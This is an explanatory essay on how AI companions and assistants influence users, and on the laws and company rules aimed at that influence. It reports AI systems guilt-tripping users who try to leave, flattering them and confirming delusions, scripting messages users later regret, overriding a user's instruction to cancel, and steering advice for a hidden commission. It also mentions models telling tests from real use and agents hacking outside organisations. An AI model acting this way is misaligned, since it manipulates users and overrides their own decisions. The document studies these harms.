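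People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of those who kept writing, about 75% said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening. Guilt didn't explain the effect either, but these people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who had confided in a companion for two years might feel guiltier.

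An extra minute and a half isn't much, and most people would reply to anyone who said they had one more thing to add. The participants also hadn't chosen to leave, since the experiment told them when to say goodbye. The audit of real apps is therefore more worrying than the experiment, although it can't show where the clingy replies came from. A company may have written them into its instructions, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the model may have learned them from romantic fiction. Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

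These replies are also mostly overt, like the guilt trip that Janice's father used to stop her holiday. In a further experiment, people who received them saw the app as more manipulative and were more inclined to stop using it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has some reason to drop the begging, but less reason to drop the hint about one more thing, which kept people engaged longest.

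### Wanting more and enjoying less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two normally go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less. Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same separation between wanting and liking in people who talked regularly to an AI.

The researchers needed models that differed in friendliness and in as little else as possible. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they could add to those lists to make the model more relationship-seeking or subtract to make it more like a tool. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows an interest in the user as a friend would. Users can't easily undo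 the steering by asking the model to behave differently, as they could if the researchers had used a written instruction instead.

The trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from very cold to very warm, and to one of two topics, their own lives or British politics. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

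In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people found the warm models less engaging than they had at first and partly because they found the cold ones more so. A company that chose between the two based on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much its customers would keep enjoying the warm one.

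Warm models did, however, increase attachment. People who used them were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month, even as they felt less and less understood. They were also about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by another researcher at the institute (Gausen, 2025), describes this as people seeking more companionship while enjoying it less. But the trial recorded only what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they later did it.

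In a behavioural test at the end, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and they could either finish at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two groups.

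The researchers also tracked how each person's enjoyment of the AI and sadness at parting from it changed over time. For 23.0% of people, sadness rose while enjoyment fell, which they treat as a sign of dependence. Both rose for 45.2%, both fell for 18.1%, and 13.8% enjoyed the AI more without becoming sadder to leave it. Warm models produced one additional case of the dependent pattern for every 23 people. Warm models combined with personal conversations produced one additional case for every 11 people, compared with cold models and political conversations.

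By these figures, about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. Most of the 23.0% would probably have shown it whichever model they had. The classification also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who was miserable without the AI. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and some of the rise may have been regret at the end of a paid study that 93% of them enjoyed. That can't explain the gap between warm and cold models, because the study ended for everyone, but it makes the 23.0% a poor estimate of how many people become dependent.

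Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and very warm models put people off. The researchers scored 100 commercial models and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the level where attachment peaked. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have become attached to the flattery as well as the friendliness.

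People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, though less so as the weeks went by. After a month, the warm models had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, which makes growing attachment more of a worry. People who had discussed their personal lives were in very slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about politics.

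### Do companions make people less lonely?

Other studies are more encouraging. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 3% credited the app with stopping them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but it would be wrong to dismiss 30 people who say the app may have saved their lives. In a randomised trial in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues found that Therabot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did.

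These results needn't contradict the four-week trial. Therabot's designers built it to treat illness, and its users were ill. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of the public, many of whom presumably weren't lonely and had little to gain. A companion might also help for a week and then stop helping, as the fading boost to mood suggests.

Studies of people's ordinary use tend to find worse outcomes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. A 12-month survey of 2,149 people, reported by PsyPost, suggests that turning to chatbots when lonely may make the loneliness worse.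 SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in which the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few friends.

The evidence is too weak to support SmarterArticles' conclusion that confiding in a machine works "in the wrong direction", because unhappy people with nobody else to talk to are likely to confide more in a chatbot, whatever it does for them. A survey that follows people over time can show whether the loneliness or the chatting came first, but something else, such as a divorce, may have caused both.

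Psychologists also disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, but that the studies don't demonstrate attachment in the full psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. The four-week trial is compatible with that conclusion, since it found early signs of dependence and no measurable harm from the warm models.

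### Letting the assistant decide

Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her brother over their mother's house and asks a chatbot about it every night. The chatbot could convince her that he is plotting to cheat her when he isn't. It could tell her that protecting herself matters more than keeping the family together, when she would say the opposite if she thought about it. Or it could write a message cutting him off, and she could send it unchanged even though it doesn't express what she cares about.

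Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere use these three categories to define "situational disempowerment" in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). A conversation disempowers people if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Transcripts rarely show whether this happened, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation could plausibly have had such an effect.

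The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service over a week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe, so that no researcher had to read anyone's chats. The rates are easier to read in Anthropic's account than in the paper.

| What may be distorted | Severe case | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
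|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, across several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column counts conversations in which, for example, a user seemed to act on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. It probably misses many cases, because people don't always come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out. Futurism reported that one conversation in 1,300 "led to reality distortion", but that figure counts conversations that might have led to it.

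Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted belief, if its users and model resembled Claude's.

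False beliefs usually developed when a user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the user built on it. Claude seldom made up the original idea. Some users came to believe that spies were following them, and others that they were prophets. Users also asked Claude for value judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It wrote whole romantic exchanges for users to send, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Some users sent such messages and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

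The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severely attached to Claude in 1 in 1,200. The user could hardly function without Claude in 1 in 2,500 conversations, asking things like "should I shower or eat first", and treated it as a supreme authority in 1 in 3,900, sometimes calling it "Master".

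The more severe these factors were, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. Among conversations with that potential, attachment and deference to authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. This is some evidence that attachment makes people more willing to hand over their judgement. But the same model rated everything from the same text, so a long, emotional conversation could score highly on several scales even if none of the things measured caused another.

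### Ratings and the trend over time

Among chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts and regretted it. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because a user who believes, for example, that Claude has uncovered a conspiracy is grateful for the discovery.

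Training on thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore encourage such replies. To test whether Anthropic's own training signal also encourages them, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each. For each prompt, they picked the reply scored highest by one of the company's preference models, which predict what people will like. The model was also meant to favour honest and harmless replies. Picking the highest-scoring replies didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much. That is better than following the ratings, but it means this part of training wouldn't remove the problem.

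In more than 500,000 rated conversations, the rate of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. New Claude models came out shortly before then, but the rise took months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

The rise may partly reflect a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates those mistakes, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 7.1% even though users are handing over no more judgement than before. People may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.

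### What a transcript leaves out

Two women might each ask Claude to write a message breaking off contact with a brother, then send it unchanged. The first has wanted to do this for ten years but couldn't find the words. The second was only irritated with her brother until Claude called him abusive. If neither mentions her history, a classifier may give both conversations the same rating, although the first woman acted on her own values and the second perhaps didn't.

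A classifier can detect that someone asked for a verdict, accepted it without argument and said they had sent the message. It can also detect many false beliefs, because they can be checked against facts. A person's values can't be checked against anything outside that person, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have such a check. They compare what they measure to a doctor's power over a patient, which could do harm but usually doesn't. Following Carl Rogers, they hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that replaces a user's judgement with a wiser one may still disempower that user.

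Regret is the best clue in the text, but a weak one. Ruth might regret a message that expressed exactly what she felt, because her brother took it badly. She might also never regret one that betrayed her values, if the chatbot had changed how she judged it. The same difficulty arose with her taste for risk, and it may be why the researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements in the main sample. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they could hardly have seen a change that took fifty evenings.

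The ratings contain errors. The classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Errors matter most for the rarest categories. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 conversations marked severe. Interviewing users would help more than improving the classifier, because researchers could ask people what they had wanted beforehand and what they thought a month later.

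### Deaths and delusions

The most serious claims about chatbots come from individual cases. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that one of the company's chatbot characters had drawn him into an intense romantic and sexual relationship and urged him to "come home" to it just before he died. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had also died by suicide, aged 16, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and that the company had weakened its safeguards to keep people using the product. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help many times.

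A complaint presents one side's case and selects the worst passages from months of messages. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no trial tested her claims. Chat logs can still be strong evidence of what a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot told a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his parents, that was dangerous whether or not it caused his death.

Counting such cases can't show how often chatbots cause deaths. Families can sue only if they find the conversations, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide don't appear in court records. Some of the users who died would have died without a chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the worldwide rate of roughly 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would leave troubling conversations behind. To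 estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots.

Reports of delusions raise a similar problem. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness could cause the conversations. The chatbot could then make the illness worse by agreeing with the delusions, and the exchanges in which Claude confirmed stories of persecution show how that might happen. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. This estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill.

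### Choosing to rely on a better adviser

Anthropic stresses that the users in its study weren't passive victims. They asked Claude what to do, and the company describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. A defender of these users could argue that following advice needn't make them less autonomous, just as a patient doesn't lose autonomy by letting her doctor choose her antibiotics. On this view, if a chatbot gives better advice than a user could give herself, following it may be the most sensible use of her own judgement.

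Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still controls the journey. In their view, deference becomes disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that aren't really the person's own.

Whether the objection succeeds for a particular user depends partly on whether the adviser's judgement is better than the user's. The analysts who worked with an AI agent made fewer serious mistakes than those without one, so they had reason to rely on it. Users have less reason to rely on AI in personal matters. In a 2025 trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's advice about their lives, but that it didn't improve their wellbeing. A chatbot has only Ruth's account of the quarrel with her brother. If it tends to agree with her,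 she may end up relying on her own first impression with more confidence than it deserves.

Whether it makes sense to defer to someone also depends on the subject. A financial adviser can know better than Ruth which fund suits her goals, because Ruth has already supplied the goals. It is less clear how a chatbot could know better than she does whether her brother is worth forgiving. An old friend sometimes can, but Ruth can compare the friend's view with years of shared experience and decide whether it fits. A user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" has stopped making that comparison.

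Reliance is also easier to defend if the person could stop. Someone who asks Claude to draft difficult emails, changes what sounds wrong and could manage without it next week is still in charge. Attachment weakens this defence because a person may stay with an adviser to avoid the pain of leaving, and their staying is then weak evidence that the advice is good. Someone who has lost confidence in their own judgement may also find it hard to stop, even if they were confident when they chose to rely on the adviser.

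Finally, letting an assistant carry out a task doesn't mean agreeing to let it change the task. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that use what they have learned about someone to override a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some had an assistant that was supposed to write a letter cancelling something but wrote one that only suspended it, and 75.0% of them sent the letter. Some may have decided that a suspension was the better idea, in which case the assistant persuaded them. But 11 of those who sent it still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, so the assistant they had relied on to write a letter had also made the decision for them.

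## Rules and safeguards against manipulation

Few laws deal directly with the kinds of influence described so far. The most ambitious is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some manipulation by AI systems. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But they cover manipulation only if it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which is often the hardest part to prove.

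### What an authority has to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. An authority has to establish every element in the relevant column below, and a plausible causal link between those elements.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
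| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort it materially | The same |
| Decision | The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result | No such requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | The same |

The European Commission explained these elements in guidelines issued in February 2025. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A chatbot that picked up manipulative tactics because they earned approval in training can break the ban. If the manipulation is "merely incidental", though, the company doesn't break the ban as long as it took suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so a chatbot that copied Janice's father could break it even if it was open about the guilt trip.

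A distortion is material only if its effect is more than minor. Authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider a single person if the manipulation is personalised. An informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting the choice. Very few chatbot users know the last of these, so the scope of the rule depends heavily on how authorities interpret "appreciably" impairing the ability to make an informed decision.

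The second ban applies even if the system didn't impair a person's decision, because children and other vulnerable people may already be less able to make informed decisions. But it covers only a short list of vulnerabilities. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. An authority that wanted to protect lonely adults from a companion app would have to use the first ban.

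Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and whether small effects add up. In the Commission's view, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking is lawful, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The Act therefore permits some harm from the way a system influences people if the outcome is good enough.

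### A companion app that discourages leaving

A companion app might answer every goodbye by hinting that it has more to say or by complaining that the user is abandoning it. An authority could probably show that this technique is manipulative. It could also show that people stay longer, as they did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Whether the technique impairs an informed decision is less clear, because most of the people who kept writing knew they wanted to leave.

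The case would probably fail because the authority would struggle to show significant harm. The hint added 82 seconds in that experiment, which would come to about eight hours a year if it worked every night. That is annoying but hardly significant, so the authority would have to show that the replies make people dependent in a way that damages their health or their lives. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues wouldn't help the authority much, because it didn't test farewells and found no measurable harm from warm models, a result the company could cite in its defence.

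The Commission's examples have the same gap. One companion app may break the ban because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Another is human-like and makes people "more engaged", but it doesn't break the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. An authority assessing a real app would have to decide which example it resembled, and the two kinds of app might give much the same replies.

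The case would have a better chance if the user were 13, because it could then rely on the second ban. The Commission accepts that a risk tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children. Lost sleep, falling marks and lost contact with friends would be evidence of harm, although the company could still blame something else in the child's life.

### An adviser paid to favour one fund

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin and has €1,000 to invest. Her bank's AI assistant recommends a fund that charges 1.2% a year over an equivalent one that charges 0.2%, because the more expensive fund pays the bank a commission. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but it doesn't mention the commission.

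The bank could argue that true statements aren't a deceptive technique. But the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions. The Commission also says that lawful persuasion includes explaining the AI system's objectives, and this assistant doesn't explain its own.

To show that the assistant changes people's decisions, an authority with access to it could run an experiment like Greubel and colleagues', randomly assigning people to versions with and without the instruction to favour the fund.

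Harm is again the weak point in the case. The higher fee costs Ruth about €10 a year. A million customers losing that amount would lose €10 million in total, but the Commission's guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be significant. If the assistant had put a pensioner's life savings into a risky fund just before a crash, the loss would be large enough, but the bank could argue that the market caused it.

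Ordinary consumer law may be more useful in both cases, because it doesn't require the harm to be significant. Ruth's bank also has to follow financial rules on conflicts of interest.

### Enforcement by late 2026

Authorities could not enforce the bans until 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles systems such as ChatGPT, whose developers also make the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most others, probably including Ruth's bank and any small companion app that runs on another company's model. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

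Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October followed incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations. These requests concern security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). No authority seems to have announced a penalty under the manipulation bans by early December 2026.

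Four months is too short to conclude that the bans don't work. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because nobody had experience enforcing them. The Commission decided to keep monitoring AI companions and addictive design.

Italy fined the company behind Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly because it didn't check users' ages properly, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

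### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires a reminder of this at least every three hours. California requires reminders that often only for users the company knows are minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

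These laws are much easier to enforce than the EU's bans, because anyone can check whether a reminder appeared. But a reminder doesn't address most of the manipulation researchers have measured. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that flattering advice came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on their judgement. The AI Act has also required chatbots to identify themselves since August 2026, but that may not weaken their influence either.

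An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. This requirement came close to banning Skinner's variable schedules, but lawmakers removed it before the bill passed.

China's internet regulator took a broader approach in draft rules for human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft bars companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Companies must also remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave an emotional companion easily when they ask to. An inspector could check compliance with the rule on leaving by saying goodbye to the companion, which would take five minutes and not require proof of harm.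 The draft also requires companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, so they would have to monitor intimate conversations more closely to protect people.

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the same would apply to general chatbots (Roeingh, 2026). In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. A four-week trial on adults needed more than 2,000 people, and it would be unethical to run a trial designed to make children dependent.

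### Addictive design in court and in new proposals

American courts have dealt with addictive design mainly through negligence law. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading people about how safe its platforms were.

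The Los Angeles case shows that a person can convince a jury that a platform's design harmed them. The woman's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her suffering, not the only cause, and they could use the companies' internal documents as evidence. But the verdict came more than a decade after she began using the platforms, and another jury could decide the next person's case differently.

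The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would prohibit any business from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

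Unlike the AI Act's bans, this one wouldn't require significant harm. Two smaller changes could also matter for companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a consumer decision, so a company couldn't defend its app's clingy farewells by arguing that they don't affect any purchase. They also note that people could count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, not just their age or a disability. Someone who has just lost a partner might therefore get protection that the AI Act's second ban doesn't offer.

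Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the European Commission's proposal would let people switch off addictive features. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that a leaked draft also covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong conversations. The Commission estimates that its measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The objection is a good one, because people who struggle to stop watching are unlikely to look for a setting that would help them stop. EDRi, the campaign group where Domínguez de Olazábal works, had asked in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) for features that encourage people to spend more time or money to be off by default.

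### What the companies promise

Companies have also written their own rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks describe how each company plans to manage severe risks from its most capable models, and most of the measures are voluntary.

The EU's rules for advanced general-purpose models put some legal pressure behind such plans. Providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, and can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That would cover an assistant with a hidden political leaning and millions of users, but not a companion app that kept a few thousand lonely people up at night. Signatories, including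 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to testing their models for this risk, deciding in advance how much of it is acceptable and reporting to the AI Office. The office can demand documents, test models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as an "exploratory" capability level. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a model at this level as one that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The experiments with Ruth's two funds are part of the research behind the tests for this level, which Google runs and judges. Because the level concerns misuse, it doesn't cover a Google product that slowly makes ordinary users more dependent.

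OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a main category of risk in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version, in 2023, had included it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Because it has signed the EU's Code, it still has to assess this risk in the EU.

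OpenAI sets out its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. Under these rules, the assistant shouldn't steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selectively emphasising some viewpoints. It may help write political arguments for a general audience, but not messages crafted to manipulate particular people or groups. A later addition on emotional reliance directs the assistant to support people's relationships with others instead of encouraging isolation.

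Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude may influence people through evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. The constitution's rule of thumb is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This rule catches hidden influence, and the rule against exploiting weaknesses covers open manipulation such as guilt trips. The constitution also treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This standard is close to Christman's test and has the same difficulty when the chatbot has shaped that reflection.

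Businesses that build on Claude can limit what it discusses or give it a different name, but they may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. An adviser that gives a user only true reasons but doesn't disclose a commission is harder to classify. Anthropic would have to decide whether the omission amounts to deception.

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering people when the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what the model does. But outsiders can test only what they have access to, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

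Cheong proposes that companies set up AI review boards, modelled on those for research on human subjects, and that developers adopt professional ethics rules like those of doctors and lawyers. Before Facebook made people's feeds gloomier, such a board could have asked why the company wanted to do it. But a board that a company appoints and pays may be reluctant to reject profitable projects.

### Proven harm or forbidden techniques

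The main disagreement about these rules is whether they should require proof of harm. People who favour this requirement worry that banning techniques regardless of harm would prohibit ordinary persuasion. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer appeals to fear, and a charity that shows a starving child appeals to guilt. If companies faced large fines whenever a chatbot made similar appeals, they would probably make its answers bland, and people would lose some good advice. Governments would also gain the power to decide which arguments are too emotional, and some would abuse it.

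Detecting manipulation is also difficult in practice, because when manipulation is rare, most of the replies a detector flags can be honest. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 manipulative ones and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged replies would be honest. Real detectors may do worse, since the researchers who built the DISARM warnings agreed only moderately about which replies were manipulative.

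The case for banning techniques starts from consent. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking has wronged the patient even if the operation succeeds, and bypassing someone's judgement may be a wrong of the same kind. A harm threshold does not cover that wrong, or small losses spread over millions of people, such as Ruth's €10. It also lets a company profit for years while researchers gather evidence that the company mostly holds. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, regulators who wait for individual victims will face the same problem repeatedly.

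As a compromise, EDRi suggests presuming that a design is unfair if it removes cues to stop or profiles people's emotions. A company could still defend the design, but it would have to produce the evidence. That seems reasonable because the company has test results that users lack, though the rule would be harder on small firms that have never run tests.

The two sides also tend to have different techniques in mind. An honest companion doesn't need to obstruct a user who wants to leave, and an honest adviser doesn't need to hide a commission, so banning these practices outright would do little harm. Appeals to fear and guilt have honest uses, so it is sensible to require proof of harm, or at least of deception, before punishing them. The Digital Fairness Act would work partly like this, by blacklisting designs that are always unfair. Companies can invent new designs faster than parliaments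 can ban them, so the Commission would be able to extend the digital part of the list itself. Sibony and colleagues want it to have that power over the whole list, including offline practices.

Neither approach works well against a bias that an assistant picked up in training, like the Greenfields agent's, because the bias may involve no forbidden technique and do little harm to any one user. The repeated questioning that could expose sponsored recommendations might also expose this kind of bias, so a duty to let outside auditors question assistants in this way would probably do more against it than a ban.
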